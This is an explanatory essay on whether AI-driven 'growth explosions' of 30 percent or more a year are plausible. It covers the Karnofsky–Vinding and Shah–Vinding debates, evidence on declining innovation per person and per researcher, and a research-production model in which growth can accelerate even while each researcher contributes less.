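# Growth explosions: whether they need more innovation per person or only more effort, and what room for improvement says about their likelihood

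## What a growth explosion is, and the two questions about it

A growth explosion is a hypothetical period in which the world economy grows at least ten times faster than it does today. World output now rises by roughly 3 percent a year, so the usual threshold is 30 percent. World growth has never come close to that rate in any period on record. Some forecasters expect an explosion this century because they think advanced artificial intelligence (AI) could take over most of the work people do, including research. Others expect growth to keep slowing, as it has since the 1960s.

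Much of the disagreement is about two questions. Does an explosion require each innovator to produce far more than innovators do now, or only far more innovators, most of them machines? And what can we infer about the chance of an explosion from how far today's technologies are from their physical limits? Electric motors, for instance, already work nearly as well as physics allows, but people who agree on this draw quite different conclusions from it.

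### Growth rates and doubling times

Gross world product (GWP) is the value of everything the world economy produces in a year. Its growth rate is the percentage by which that value rises each year, after adjusting for inflation. Because growth compounds, the doubling time (how long the economy takes to double in size) is often easier to grasp than the percentage. For a growth rate g, written as a fraction, the doubling time in years is ln 2 / ln(1 + g).

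| Growth per year | Doubling time | Size after ten years (today = 1) |
|---|---|---|
| 3 percent | 23 years | 1.3 |
| 30 percent | 2 years 8 months | 14 |
| 1,000 percent | 3.5 months | 26 billion |

An economy growing at 30 percent a year would roughly quadruple by the time a newborn started school. The last figure in the table shows that growth of 1,000 percent could only last a short time.

### Where to set the bar

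In *Could Advanced AI Drive Explosive Economic Growth?*, a report for the grant-making organisation Open Philanthropy (now Coefficient Giving), Davidson (2021) defined explosive growth as growth in gross world product (GWP) above 30 percent a year and asked whether it could happen by 2100. His colleague Ajeya Cotra had used a similar figure, defining "transformative AI" as AI that drives GWP to grow by 20 to 30 percent a year. Davidson wanted to know whether economics gave strong reasons to dismiss her forecasts of transformative AI, and he concluded that it did not. He thought explosive growth by 2100 was plausible but far from certain, and he thought the same of stagnation.

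Magnus Vinding, a philosopher who doubts that an explosion is coming, usually means growth faster than Davidson's 30 percent a year. He gives a probability below 20 percent to the claim that self-improving AI will produce an economy that doubles in less than a year, which means growth above 100 percent. Elsewhere he calls an explosion unlikely, and growth of more than 1,000 percent a year especially unlikely. He acknowledges the difference from Davidson, noting that 30 percent is far closer to today's growth than to the 6,300 percent a year of an economy that doubles every two months.

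People's probabilities for "an explosion" are hard to compare without knowing which definition each person is using. At 50 percent growth a year, the world economy would double in about 20 months. That meets Davidson's definition of explosive growth but falls short of the doubling within a year that Vinding argues against. The difference in definitions explains only part of the dispute, because Vinding doesn't expect the milder explosion either. He thinks growth rates will most likely keep falling gradually.

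### Technology, research and the ideas feedback loop

In growth models, output depends on inputs such as labour (the work people do) and capital (machines, buildings and other equipment), and on the technology level. The technology level, written A, is how much a given set of inputs can produce, and innovation raises it. Economists can't observe A directly, so they usually track it through total factor productivity (TFP), which is output per combined unit of labour and capital. If output rises by 3 percent while the combined quantity of labour and capital rises by 2 percent, TFP has grown by about 1 percent.

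In the standard models, accumulating capital cannot keep an economy growing forever. Davidson asks the reader to imagine adding machines while the number of workers and the technology stay fixed. Eventually every worker's hands are full, and another machine adds very little. Long-run growth in output per person then has to come from better technology, so arguments about growth explosions quickly turn to research effort (R), the quality-adjusted amount of work that people or machines put into finding new ideas.

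The main argument for an explosion starts from the fact that output can fund research effort. On the account that Davidson favours, for most of history better ideas raised output, higher output supported more people, and more people had more ideas. Economists call this the ideas feedback loop. It offers an explanation of why growth sped up over thousands of years and why it then stopped speeding up. The loop broke from about 1880, when people in the richest countries had fewer children as output rose, so extra output no longer led to more people.

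AI could close the loop again. If AI systems can replace human labour very effectively, both in ordinary production and in research, then more ideas bring more output, more output pays for more AI systems, and those systems find more ideas. Davidson expects by default that growth would then accelerate as it did before 1880. But he also takes seriously that each further 1 percent improvement in technology seems to need more research effort than the last, which slows the loop. Over about 80 years, the number of researchers has grown exponentially while the growth rate of income per person in the leading economies has only stayed constant.

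### Fast growth and accelerating growth

A threshold such as 30 percent doesn't specify what happens after the economy crosses it. Growth might jump to 30 percent and stay there, which would be exponential growth like today's, only faster. Or the growth rate might itself keep rising, which economists call super-exponential growth. If growth started at 3 percent and the rate doubled every time output doubled, the first doubling would take about 17 years, the second about 8 and the third about 4. Output would become infinite after about 33 years. No real economy can do that, so any such acceleration has to stop at some point, which could be before growth passes 30 percent or long after.

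Some mechanisms can produce only steady growth. If machines could do every job, including building more machines, but technology stood still, twice as many machines would produce twice as much output, enough to build twice as many new machines. The percentage growth rate might be very high, but it would not rise. Davidson traces acceleration to increasing returns to accumulable inputs, which are inputs that people can increase by investing output in them, as they do with machines. Returns are increasing when doubling these inputs more than doubles output. This can happen if investment produces better technology as well as more machines.

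### Innovation per whom?

The phrase "innovation per capita" becomes ambiguous once machines do research. Innovation per researcher is the percentage growth of technology divided by research effort, including that of AI researchers. Innovation per human is the same growth divided by the number of people alive, regardless of how much machines contribute.

The two can move in opposite directions. Take a world with 100 human researchers whose technology improves by 1 percent a year. Add 9,900 AI researchers of the same quality, keep the human population as it was, and suppose that technology now improves by 20 percent a year. Innovation per researcher has fallen to a fifth of what it was. Innovation per human has risen twentyfold. (The numbers are invented; whether real research would respond that well is a separate matter.)

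### Karnofsky and Vinding

*Forecasting transformative AI* (Karnofsky 2021) argued that predicting transformative AI within a few decades is less extraordinary than it sounds. The essay, published on 17 August 2021, was one of four in which Holden Karnofsky, who had prompted Davidson's investigation, summarised technical reports on when such AI might arrive. He defined transformative AI more loosely than Cotra did, as AI powerful enough to bring about a qualitatively different future, and in particular AI that could automate essentially all the human activities that speed up science and technology.

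Vinding objected that the essay did not engage with the best reasons for doubt, which he had listed that June. Karnofsky thought the list mainly showed that current trends do not suggest a coming explosion, and he more or less agreed with that. He wrote that if he had only economic trends to go by, he would put the chance of an explosion this century well below 50 percent, perhaps at 5 to 10 percent. He based his higher estimate on analysis of AI itself.

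Karnofsky thought the most promising counterargument on the list was that many technologies cannot become orders of magnitude more efficient. But he was predicting enough acceleration to develop something as transformative as digital people, meaning people whose minds run as software, not that any particular energy technology would improve that much. He allowed that someone might argue that key bottlenecks are too close to their efficiency limits for such acceleration, but he thought Vinding's case was not specific enough to show this.

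Vinding then argued that new scientific insights per human have declined rapidly, and that even digital people might fail to set off an explosion because most of the insights may already have been found. Karnofsky replied that he had never assumed steady insights per mind. The growth models he relied on already included the rising difficulty of finding ideas and discussed it at length, so the objection would have to be quantitative. He still considered the decline relevant, and said he would have written the whole series very differently if insights per human had held steady and growth had not slowed. He thought the broad trends made the developments plausible but did not strongly imply them, and the AI-specific analysis raised his estimate to somewhat above even odds for this century.

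Vinding was not persuaded that Karnofsky had answered the objection. Progress in computer hardware had been slowing for years, and he asked whether Karnofsky expected an explosion there or thought that growth could explode without one. He suspected that they disagreed mainly about what to expect from hardware.

### Shah and Vinding

Vinding returned to the subject in an essay that had appeared by March 2023. It contrasts two views of progress. In the first, human thinking is by far the main bottleneck, so growth explodes once machines think better than people. In the second, thinking is one of many bottlenecks, such as energy and hardware manufacturing, and machines overtake people gradually, task by task, while growth continues roughly on trend. Vinding finds the second more plausible.

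Rohin Shah, an AI safety researcher, asked why one could not accept the second picture's account of bottlenecks and gradual overtaking and still expect an explosion. Vinding conceded that the picture does not rule out an explosion, but he thinks it makes one much less likely, because there is no single bottleneck whose removal would unblock everything else. He also pointed to the decline in innovations per capita, which he considers one cause of the slowdown since the 1960s.

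In one part of the discussion, Shah called that decline the strongest challenge to his own view. In another, he wrote that falling innovation per capita seemed consistent with explosive growth, because the feedback loop works by enlarging the "population" of people and AI systems that look for ideas. He noted that he had said the opposite in a previous thread (quite possibly the first remark) and added that he should go through the mathematics to check his understanding.

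Shah argued that there could be many more innovators because machines that matched human performance could multiply faster than people. A skilled worker takes about 20 years to raise and train, and nobody can invest money in making more people and expect a return. Machines would have neither limit. Even if chips stopped becoming more efficient, far more factories could make them, more mines could supply the factories, and software could improve. But Shah did not think that building more machines would be enough, and he too considered explosive growth unlikely without any gains in efficiency.

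Vinding answered that the number of robots in use was growing by roughly 12 percent a year. If robots became the economic population that mattered, their numbers kept growing at that pace, and innovation per head kept falling, total growth would still not exceed 12 percent. Shah saw no reason to project that rate forward. He said that general-purpose robots were still mostly a research technology, and that projecting their growth was like predicting the spread of cheap fusion power from the rate at which people build fusion plants today.

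Vinding and Shah also disagreed about physical limits. Vinding gave examples of machines that already run at around 90 percent efficiency. Shah replied that progress usually comes from new technologies, so it matters little that some old ones are nearly perfect. Vinding agreed about new technologies but pointed to measures that stay relevant as devices change. Signals already cross the Earth about as fast as they ever will, and the efficiency of solar cells has risen more than fortyfold since the late 1800s and can at most roughly double again. This did not persuade Shah, who argued that a handful of measures with little room for improvement cannot show that few important ones have a lot. He could also name measures with plenty of room, such as the cost-effective speed of moving matter around the planet.

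Vinding said that this was not his claim. He distinguished how much room for improvement remains from how likely an explosion is. He wrote that humanity is obviously far from the ultimate limits in many fields. He still thinks an explosion is unlikely, partly because future innovations look harder to reach than past ones, and he counts the exhausted measures as modest evidence for that.

Shah thought his own model predicted the same observations. He argued that progress looks like picking the low-hanging fruit at any date, and that growth rose over history because people put in ever more effort. Someone around the year 0 could have said that gains like those from agriculture, cities and trade would never come again, but would have been wrong to expect slower growth as a result. Vinding rejected the comparison because nothing in the ancient world had reached an ultimate limit, as the speed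 of communication now has. He also argued that extra effort no longer seems to outweigh the difficulty of finding further improvements, since total factor productivity growth in the United States has drifted down for decades while the number of researchers has kept rising. Shah accepted declining growth rates as evidence against his model.

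## How innovation per person is measured, and what it has done

Vinding and Shah both treated innovation per capita as falling. Whether it has fallen depends on whether one divides by all people or by researchers, and on what one counts as innovation. That could be the number of inventions on a historian's list, the number of patents, the absolute gain in a measure such as crop yield, or the percentage gain.

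Over some decades, an imaginary country's population grows from 1 million to 2 million, its number of researchers from 1,000 to 3,000, and their output from 100 notable inventions a year to 240. Its technology level rises from 100 to 400. It grows by 2 percent a year at both the start and the end, which is 2 points a year at the start and 8 points a year at the end.

| Measure (per year) | Start | End | Direction |
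|---|---|---|---|
| Inventions per million people | 100 | 120 | up |
| Inventions per 1,000 researchers | 100 | 80 | down |
| Points of technology per million people | 2 | 4 | up |
| Points of technology per 1,000 researchers | 2 | 2.7 | up |
| Percentage growth per million people | 2 | 1 | down |
| Percentage growth per 1,000 researchers | 2 | 0.7 | down |

Three of these figures rise and three fall, although they all describe the same history. The last row matters most for growth explosions, because an explosion is measured in percentage growth and would depend on adding researchers, most of them machines.

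### Inventions per head

Huebner (2005), in *A possible declining trend for worldwide innovation*, divided the number of important technological developments each year by the world's population. He took the developments from *The History of Science and Technology* (2004), by Bryan Bunch and Alexander Hellemans. The book lists 8,583 events, and he used the 7,198 that came after the Dark Ages, starting in 1453.

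Measured by decade, innovation per person was highest around 1845. The smooth curve Huebner fitted to the data peaks in 1873 and then falls throughout the twentieth century. There were more innovations in total in the twentieth century than in the nineteenth, but population grew by a larger proportion.

Huebner thought technology was approaching an economic limit, beyond which new technologies would be physically possible but not worth their cost. He expected innovation per person to follow a bell curve as technology approached this limit, and he adjusted the curve for population growth. Multiplying the curve by population and summing over all years gives his estimate of the total number of innovations there will ever be. By his estimate, 85 percent of them had happened by 2004, and the share would reach 90 percent in 2018 and 95 percent in 2038.

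The limit follows from the choice of a bell curve, which has a finite area under it and so gives a finite total when fitted to any rate that has risen and then fallen. The only alternative Huebner considered was a rate that rises exponentially forever. He did not test a rate that falls for a while and then levels off above zero, which would imply no limit. He allowed that the decline might come from the limits of the human brain rather than those of technology, in which case he thought inventions such as artificial intelligence might raise the rate again.

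Shah objects that lists of this kind can miss recent innovations, because it can take decades to see which developments were important. A book from 2004 may leave out much of what later historians would include from the 1990s. Shah also argues that compilers can list only what they have heard of, and keeping up gets harder as research splits into more specialities. Bailey (2005), in *Creative Accounting*, reports a related complaint from John Smart, president of the Acceleration Studies Foundation, that much progress goes unseen because it happens inside familiar products. The automobile counts as one major innovation, but a Model T and a Toyota Prius use very different technologies.

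Huebner thought the bias went the other way. The list has 37 separate events for space shuttle missions between 1981 and 2003, and he noted that one could see all but the first as marginal improvements. If he had removed such entries, the decline would have been steeper. It is hard to say who is right without a rule for what counts as one innovation.

Patent counts don't depend on a compiler's judgment about which innovations to list. They also let Huebner look at a single country, which matters because much of the world's population growth took place in poor countries that contributed little new technology. He divided the number of patents issued to US residents by the US population and found a peak in 1916 (Bailey gives 1915). By Bailey's account, the rate had halved by 1985 but was back to 75 percent of its peak by 1999, and Smart found that newer data brought it to 95 percent. This recovery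 does not look like the declining side of a bell curve. But patent counts can also change because a patent office grants patents more or less readily, even when inventors' work stays the same.

*Innovation and Development over the (Very) Long Run* (Buera, Kornejew and colleagues, 2026) uses a much longer list and gets a different result from the earlier ones. It used large language models to find technological innovations in English Wikipedia and record when and where each one first worked. The list has 54,079 innovations, dating from prehistory, when they include hunting weapons, to 1999. It stops there because Wikipedia may not yet cover later innovations fully, which is Shah's point about recency.

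One measure divides the number of Wikipedia innovations from the previous 50 years by each country's population. In the United States, this figure has risen steadily for more than two centuries. In Britain, it was extraordinarily high during and after the First Industrial Revolution and has stagnated since. In Germany and France, it fell after the Second World War. US patents per head, by contrast, fell for decades after 1916 while Wikipedia innovations per head kept rising. Both measures divide by the US population, so the difference must come from what they count.

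Buera and colleagues compared their counts with patent applications from 1970 to 1999 and found that countries with higher counts per person also tended to have more patent applications per person. This check can't show whether the counts are comparable across centuries, because it compares countries within one short period. Wikipedia's editors may know more about the technology of their own lifetimes, which would make recent decades look more inventive than they were.

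Their data also show why a country's own innovation per person is a poor guide to its growth. Between 1950 and 2000, output per person rose about elevenfold in Japan and sixfold in China, although neither country produced many innovations per person. Both could use inventions from other countries, so the relevant measure for forecasting world growth is innovation worldwide.

### Total progress and progress per head

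Cowen and Southwood (2019), in *Is the rate of scientific progress slowing down*, surveyed many of these measures and found that those of progress per person mostly show a slowdown, while those of total progress mostly look healthy. World output, for example, rose from well below $10 trillion in 1965 to more than $80 trillion about fifty years later. It has recently grown by 3 to 4 percent a year, which they think is faster than in earlier centuries. They conclude that whether scientific progress is slowing down depends on how much weight one gives to each kind of measure.

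Much of the growth in the total comes from countries such as China and India adopting technologies that already existed. Cowen and Southwood hesitate to dismiss this as catching up, because working out how to reform an economy without losing political control is also a kind of knowledge. But a growth explosion would need new technology, since growth from adopting existing technology ends once a country has caught up.

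They think total factor productivity (TFP) is probably the best economic measure of new technology. US TFP grew by well over 2 percent a year from 1919 to 1948 and by about 2 percent a year from 1948 to 1973. Growth then averaged about 0.5 percent a year until 1995, reached 2 percent again at times in the following decade, and has been well below 1 percent since the 2008 financial crisis.

TFP misses some innovation because economists calculate it as the growth left after accounting for labour and capital. Suppose somebody invents a painkiller that lets more people go to work. Output rises, but the statistics record more labour, not better technology. If a hospital buys augmented-reality glasses for its surgeons, the statistics at first record more capital. Innovation can also take a long time to raise productivity, so part of the gain in 2018 may come from something people learned in 1983.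 Cowen and Southwood point out that these errors wouldn't distort the trend if they stayed the same size over time. They aren't sure that the errors have, but they still think at least some of the slowdown is real.

### Percentage gains per researcher

TFP growth alone does not show how much work went into it. In *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?*, Bloom, Jones and colleagues (2020) divided the percentage growth of a technology by the number of researchers working on it. They call the result research productivity, which is the same as innovation per researcher. They measured how it had changed in computer chips, crops, medicine and the US economy as a whole.

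The number of transistors that fit on a computer chip has doubled about every two years, a pattern known as Moore's law. Keeping up that pace now takes more than 18 times as many researchers as in the early 1970s, so innovation per researcher has fallen about 18-fold.

The results for crops are similar. In his Slate Star Codex essay *Is Science Slowing Down?*, Scott Alexander reports that research effort rose between 6-fold and 24-fold, depending on which research one includes. Soybean yields kept growing by about 1 percent a year, and corn yield growth, at around 3 percent, seems to have slowed. In medicine, Bloom and colleagues used gains in life expectancy as the numerator and also concluded that progress takes more and more effort.

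For the whole economy, they needed a broader measure of effort. They divided US spending on intellectual property products, a national accounts category that includes research and development (R&D), by the average wage of men with at least a bachelor's degree (Ekerdt and Wu 2024, *Self-Selection and the Diminishing Returns of Research*). The result is roughly the number of graduates that the money could have hired. According to *Ideas are getting harder to find*, an online summary of the work, this effort has risen 23-fold since the 1930s, while innovation per researcher has fallen 41-fold, or by 5.1 percent a year. The fall is larger than the rise in effort because growth itself slowed by a little under half.

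This measure is based on spending rather than headcount, so a dollar spent on laboratory equipment adds as much as a dollar spent on salaries. That could mislead once machines do much of the research. If computing that cost as much as employing one graduate did the work of ten graduates, it would still count as one researcher.

Bloom and colleagues express the decline with an equation. With A for the technology level, R for research effort and δ for a constant, it is

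growth rate of A = δ × R × A^(−β)

Dividing both sides by R gives innovation per researcher, which is δ × A^(−β). The difficulty exponent β therefore measures how fast percentage gains get harder to find as technology advances. If β is 0, they get no harder, and doubling the number of researchers always doubles the growth rate. If β is 1, innovation per researcher halves each time the technology level doubles.

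Dividing the rate at which innovation per researcher falls by the rate at which technology grows gives an estimate of β. In the US economy, innovation per researcher fell by 5.1 percent a year. TFP grew by about 1.5 percent a year over the same decades, based on an average of the rates that Cowen and Southwood give. That makes β a little over 3. If β is 3, each time the technology level doubles, the same percentage growth requires eight times as much research effort.

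The result for chips is very different. At one doubling every two years, transistor density doubled about 22 times in 45 years, making it millions of times higher, while research effort rose 18-fold. Each doubling therefore raised the effort needed for the next by only about 14 percent, which makes β roughly 0.2.

These two values of β are not quite comparable because β depends on the units used, and doubling the number of transistors on a chip is not the same as doubling what the economy can produce from given inputs. The equation also assumes that twice as many researchers working at the same time make twice as much progress. If they partly duplicate each other's work, some of the measured decline comes from that duplication, and the true β is lower.

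### Percentage gains or absolute gains

Dividing a percentage by a number of people may seem odd, and Alexander describes a conference at which many participants raised this objection with Michael Webb, a co-author of the paper. The number of transistors on a chip and the number of researchers have both grown exponentially, so nothing seems to have gone wrong if one compares those instead.

Webb replied that a discovery usually improves a technology by a percentage. If a new material makes transistors 5 percent smaller in one dimension, a chip can hold about 5 percent more of them, whether it held a hundred before or a million. The same discovery would count as 5 extra transistors on the first chip and 50,000 on the second. Webb wanted to count discoveries per researcher, so he thought the percentage was the right numerator.

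Measured in absolute rather than percentage gains, innovation per researcher has risen for chips but still fallen for the US economy. If chip density rose about 4 million-fold while effort rose 18-fold, each researcher now adds more than 200,000 times as many transistors per year as in the early 1970s. In the US economy, the technology level grew 1.5 percent a year and roughly tripled over the period, so a 41-fold fall in percentage gains per researcher is about a 14-fold fall in absolute gains. In general, absolute gains per researcher rise with technology when β is below 1 and fall when it is above 1.

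According to the Center for Global Development, a think tank, the economist Thomas Philippon studied 23 advanced countries over 129 years and found that TFP growth usually looked additive, rising by the same amount each year, rather than exponential. If that is right, the percentage growth rate can fall without anything having gone wrong with research. But additive growth would also count against an explosion, because its percentage rate keeps falling, and Philippon's pattern held while the number of researchers was growing.

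Alexander accepted the percentages but thought the decline should surprise nobody. US growth was about 2 percent a year in 1930, and by his reckoning there are now about 25 times as many researchers. If growth had risen in proportion, it would now be 50 percent a year, which he saw no reason to expect. In his view, steady growth from exponentially rising effort is normal, and a field's founders will always discover more per person than the larger groups that follow.

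### Harder ideas, weaker researchers or worse institutions

In an equation with one exponent for difficulty, the whole decline in innovation per person comes from ideas getting harder to find, but the researchers may have changed too. One explanation Alexander heard at the conference was that the best scientists would have gone into science anyway, so expanding a field mostly adds people who discover less.

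Ekerdt and Wu estimated that the average ability of US researchers fell by about 49 percent between 1960 and 2017. The share of the US labour force doing research has tripled since the 1960s, mainly because many more people go to college. Ability isn't directly observable, so they inferred it from earnings. In survey data, people who left research for other graduate jobs had earned less than the researchers who stayed, which suggests that the researchers closest to choosing other work are less able than average. Ekerdt and Wu used such patterns to build the model behind their estimate, which describes who goes to college and who becomes a researcher.

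The finding matters for forecasts because this kind of decline ends when the share of people doing research stops rising, while difficulty that comes from the ideas themselves persists. Correcting for the fall in ability makes the long-run growth that standard models predict 1.85 times higher. Predicted growth in those models is inversely proportional to β, so the correction lowers β by almost half. But β stays above zero, and the correction assumes that earnings reflect research ability.

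Works in Progress' *Scientific slowdown is not inevitable* (2022) blames institutions as well. On this view, the remaining ideas may be no harder to find, and people may have become worse at looking for them. Its examples include grant applications, which take up nearly half of scientists' time according to some studies, and a shift of research from industrial laboratories to universities, where careers depend more on publications and citations than on usefulness.

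The essay also questions case studies of single fields. Progressive rock yields less original music than it did in the 1970s, but musicians have invented new genres since. Similarly, chips might get harder to improve while people find entirely different ways to make computers more powerful. This objection is fair for the figures on chips and crops, but weaker for the figure on the whole US economy, which includes new fields that have appeared since the 1930s and still shows a 41-fold fall.

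### Patents per research dollar

Bloom and colleagues measure research effort and productivity growth, and infer from them how many ideas the research produced. Fort, Goldschlag and colleagues (2026) object in *Growth is Getting Harder to Find, Not Ideas* that this works only if more ideas always bring a matching amount of growth. If something else held growth back, such as regulation or a change in competition, it would look as though ideas had become scarce. They add that a β inferred separately for each industry and period can fit any data.

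So they split the chain in two and measured the ideas by counting patents. They linked US patents to census records of American firms for 1977 to 2021. Their data have the same overall pattern that Bloom and colleagues found, with R&D spending up threefold and growth in sales per worker roughly flat. They then ran four tests of whether ideas had become harder to find:

- **Patents per dollar.** Patents per inflation-adjusted R&D dollar rose. Earlier researchers had found a fall, but they had often looked only at companies listed on the stock market.
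- **The effect of extra spending.** In the late 1970s, a firm that raised its R&D spending by 10 percent got about 2.6 percent more patents. By the 2010s it got about 4.8 percent more.
- **Patenting at a given level of research.** In only 2 of 18 versions of the analysis did average patenting show a statistically significant long-run decline once they had controlled for research inputs.
- **From patents to growth.** Firms whose stock of patents grew faster also had faster growth in sales per worker, and this link did not weaken over time.

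Firms' growth from sources other than their own patents did decline, especially after 2002. Fort and colleagues suggest that firms may now benefit less from ideas developed elsewhere.

The paper acknowledges that patents cover only some ideas, since firms keep others secret. To allow for differences in quality, it also counts especially novel patents and citations from other firms, both of which rose relative to R&D spending. A harder problem is that a firm can raise its sales per worker by taking customers from a competitor. Its patents then predict its own growth without doing much to raise the whole economy's technology level.

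Ando, Bessen and Wang (2025), in *The Rising Returns to R&D*, found that the return US manufacturing firms earned on an extra dollar of R&D rose sharply between 1976 and 2018. But the results of R&D also seem to have become obsolete faster, and rivalry over technology increased. That would explain how research could be productive within firms while overall growth was slow, because each firm's advances would wipe out more of the value of its rivals' earlier ones.

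Laboratories and equipment may be another bottleneck. In a working paper for the Federal Reserve Bank of Kansas City, Growiec, McAdam and Mućk used patent applications from 1968 to 2019 and found that output per R&D worker rose by about 1 percent a year. They also estimated that people are a poor substitute for research equipment, and concluded that the equipment needed to find ideas has become scarce.

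A forecaster who only wants to extend the trend can use the 41-fold fall without knowing its cause, because the figure already connects research effort to economic growth. *AI and the Real Bottlenecks to Growth*, from the Economic Innovation Group, the think tank where Goldschlag works, points out that the cause does matter for predicting what a huge number of AI researchers would do. If Bloom and colleagues are right, the main constraint is that each researcher contributes less, and enough additional researchers could make up for it. If the problem is instead in turning ideas into growth, more researchers would produce more ideas, but the economy might still not grow much faster.

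## When growing research effort outruns harder ideas

If ideas have become harder to find but each extra researcher still contributes something, enough extra researchers could make up for the difficulty. The number needed depends on how much researchers duplicate one another's work, how quickly ideas get harder to find, and how much additional research the gains from better technology pay for.

### The idea-production equation

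The equation that Bloom and colleagues used assumes that twice as many researchers working at once make twice as much progress. Growth economists often relax that assumption by giving research effort an exponent of its own:

growth rate of A = δ × R^λ × A^(−β)

As before, A is the technology level, R is research effort, δ is a constant that sets the scale, and β is the difficulty exponent. The new symbol, λ, is the crowding exponent, which measures how much of a percentage rise in simultaneous research effort turns into faster progress. If λ is 1, a 100-fold increase in effort makes technology grow 100 times faster at that moment. If λ is 0.5, the same increase makes it grow only 10 times faster, perhaps because many teams pursue the same discovery. *Explosive Growth from AI Automation* (Erdil and Besiroglu, 2023) uses this equation, with different letters, to review the arguments for and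 against an explosion.

### Why a growing research staff brings steady growth

For small changes, a 1 percent rise in R raises the growth rate by λ percent of its current value, and a 1 percent rise in A lowers it by β percent. Over a year, then,

percentage change in the growth rate = λ × (growth of R) − β × (growth of A)

Growth accelerates only while λ × (growth of R) is larger than β × (growth of A). Research effort has to rise fast enough to outweigh the difficulty that progress creates, so a large or even rising effort is not enough by itself.

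Suppose λ is 1, β is 2 and the research staff grows by 4 percent a year. If technology is growing by 1 percent a year, the added effort raises that growth rate by 4 percent a year and the harder ideas lower it by 2 percent, so growth speeds up. If technology is growing by 3 percent a year, the harder ideas lower the rate by 6 percent, so growth slows down. In both cases, growth settles at 2 percent a year, where the two effects cancel. In general, growth settles at λ × (growth of R) / β, so an exponentially growing research staff produces steady growth.

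Many economists explain the past century this way. Davidson thinks there is about a 75 percent chance that exponential population growth ultimately drove the recent exponential growth of income per person. He therefore has a reason to expect slower growth without advanced AI, because the United Nations projects that population growth will slow considerably this century.

The Foundation for American Innovation's *The limits to explosive growth* quotes a calculation by Bloom and colleagues that the United States must double its research effort every 13 years to keep income per person growing at a constant rate. It comments that this would seem to badly undercut forecasts of explosive growth. But the calculation shows how fast effort must grow to sustain roughly the historical growth rate, not the fastest growth possible. The steady growth rate is proportional to the growth rate of effort, so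 research effort that doubled every year would support growth about 13 times as fast, raising technology growth from around 1.5 percent a year to about 20 percent. No human population can double every year, so the calculation does weigh heavily against an explosion in which people do the research.

The equation also shows what happens if research effort shrinks. *How Much More Innovation Before Pause?*, an essay on the blog Overcoming Bias, treats the rate of innovation as roughly proportional to the size of the world economy. The essay expects the world's population to peak in about thirty years and then decline, and innovation to decline as well. Take λ = 1, β = 3 and technology growing by 1.5 percent a year, and let research effort shrink by 1 percent a year from then on. Technology would keep improving, but more and more slowly, and it would never reach even twice its starting level.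 (The limit is about 1.8 times.)

### Closing the loop

So far we have assumed that research effort grows or shrinks for reasons outside the equation. In the ideas feedback loop, better technology raises output, which funds more research. Let research effort R rise in proportion to A^k, where A is the level of technology and k, the effort response, is the percentage by which research effort rises when technology improves by 1 percent. If output rises in proportion to technology, and a fixed share of it is spent on research at a fixed price, k is 1.

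Putting A^k in place of R in the equation gives

growth rate of A ∝ A^(λk−β)

where ∝ means "is proportional to". If λk is larger than β, each improvement in technology makes the next one come faster, and growth accelerates. If λk is smaller than β, growth slows down towards zero. Growth stays constant only if the two are exactly equal.

Davidson calls this last case a knife edge, because nothing in most growth models explains why the two sides should match exactly, and the smallest mismatch eventually sends growth towards infinity or zero. Steady growth is much easier to explain if population growth supplies researchers from outside the loop. He discusses one serious alternative, a 2020 model by the economist Peretto in which faster growth attracts new firms that spread research spending more thinly, which keeps growth steady. Davidson doubts it, partly because the number of firms would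 have to grow faster than the population, whereas many real markets have become more concentrated. The model still made him slightly more inclined to expect exponential growth.

In this notation, Davidson attributes what happened around 1880 to a fall in k. He also considered whether β was the cause, with research running into more sharply diminishing returns in the twentieth century, but he thinks this is probably wrong. In several of the models he examined, growth would have kept accelerating despite the observed diminishing returns if population had kept responding to output. Without that response, the acceleration would have ended even if ideas had been much easier to find.

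The condition for acceleration can also be written as k > β/λ, so only the ratio of the two exponents matters. We can infer that ratio from a period of steady growth, even though we can't infer either exponent separately. If technology grows at a steady rate and research effort grows three times as fast, β/λ must be 3. Erdil and Besiroglu use a value of about 0.32 for λ/β in the US economy, taken from Bloom and colleagues, so k would have to exceed about 3.1.

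A research budget that rises only in step with technology (k = 1) falls well short of the required k of about 3.1. Erdil and Besiroglu's model exceeds the threshold because people in it also invest output in machines that replace workers. Output then rises by much more than 1 percent when technology improves by 1 percent, and so does the research it funds. They find that growth accelerates if a 1 percent increase in machines raises output by more than about 0.68 percent. Ekerdt and Wu's correction for the falling average ability of researchers would lower the required k to about 1.7.

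### Innovation per researcher and innovation per human

Dividing the growth rate by R, which rises as A^k, gives

innovation per researcher ∝ A^(λk−β−k)

The exponent can be rearranged as −β − k(1−λ), which is negative whenever β > 0, λ ≤ 1 and k ≥ 0. Innovation per researcher therefore falls as technology improves, whether growth is accelerating, steady or dying out. With any crowding (λ < 1), a stronger feedback loop (larger k) makes innovation per researcher fall further for a given improvement in technology, because research effort rises by more.

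If the number of people stays fixed, innovation per human varies as A^(λk−β), just as growth does, so it rises whenever growth accelerates. Going from 2 percent growth to 30 percent then means a 15-fold increase in innovation per human.

So growth can explode without each innovator producing more, provided that enough innovators are added fast enough. Shah and Vinding can both be right about innovation per capita if they use different denominators. Vinding can expect each innovator, human or machine, to contribute less and less while Shah expects total innovation to explode. Their actual disagreement is about whether λk exceeds β, and neither gave values for these quantities in the exchange.

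Research effort is adjusted for quality, so a machine that does the work of ten good scientists counts as ten researchers. If the machines kept getting better, innovation per machine could therefore rise for a long time even while innovation per quality-adjusted researcher fell.

A fall in innovation per researcher is also poor evidence about which future to expect, because the equation implies such a fall in every case. The trend in total growth is more informative. US productivity growth slowed while the number of researchers rose, which means that λ × (growth of R) was smaller than β × (growth of A) over that period. This is evidence that β is high relative to λ. It is little evidence about how k would change if AI systems could do research, since people did nearly all the research in those decades.

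### An explosion in which innovation per researcher falls

If λ = 1, k = 1 and β = 0.5, the growth rate of technology rises with the square root of A. Going from 2 percent a year to 30 percent is a 15-fold rise, so A has to rise 225-fold. Because k is 1, research effort also rises 225-fold, and innovation per researcher falls to 15/225, or one fifteenth, of its starting level.

With these values, growth takes about 93 years to reach 30 percent. Over that time, 1/√A falls by exactly 0.01 a year, from 1 to 1/15.

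| Growth of technology (per year) | Technology and research effort (start = 1) | Innovation per researcher (start = 1) | Years from start |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 percent | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| 4 percent | 4 | 1/2 | 50 |
| 10 percent | 25 | 1/5 | 80 |
| 20 percent | 100 | 1/10 | 90 |
| 30 percent | 225 | 1/15 | 93 |

For the first 50 years not much seems to happen. Growth doubles, but only to 4 percent, and innovation per researcher halves. An economist studying those years would correctly conclude that ideas were getting harder to find, and could easily go on to conclude, wrongly, that no explosion was coming. (In the model, output would become infinite after 100 years.)

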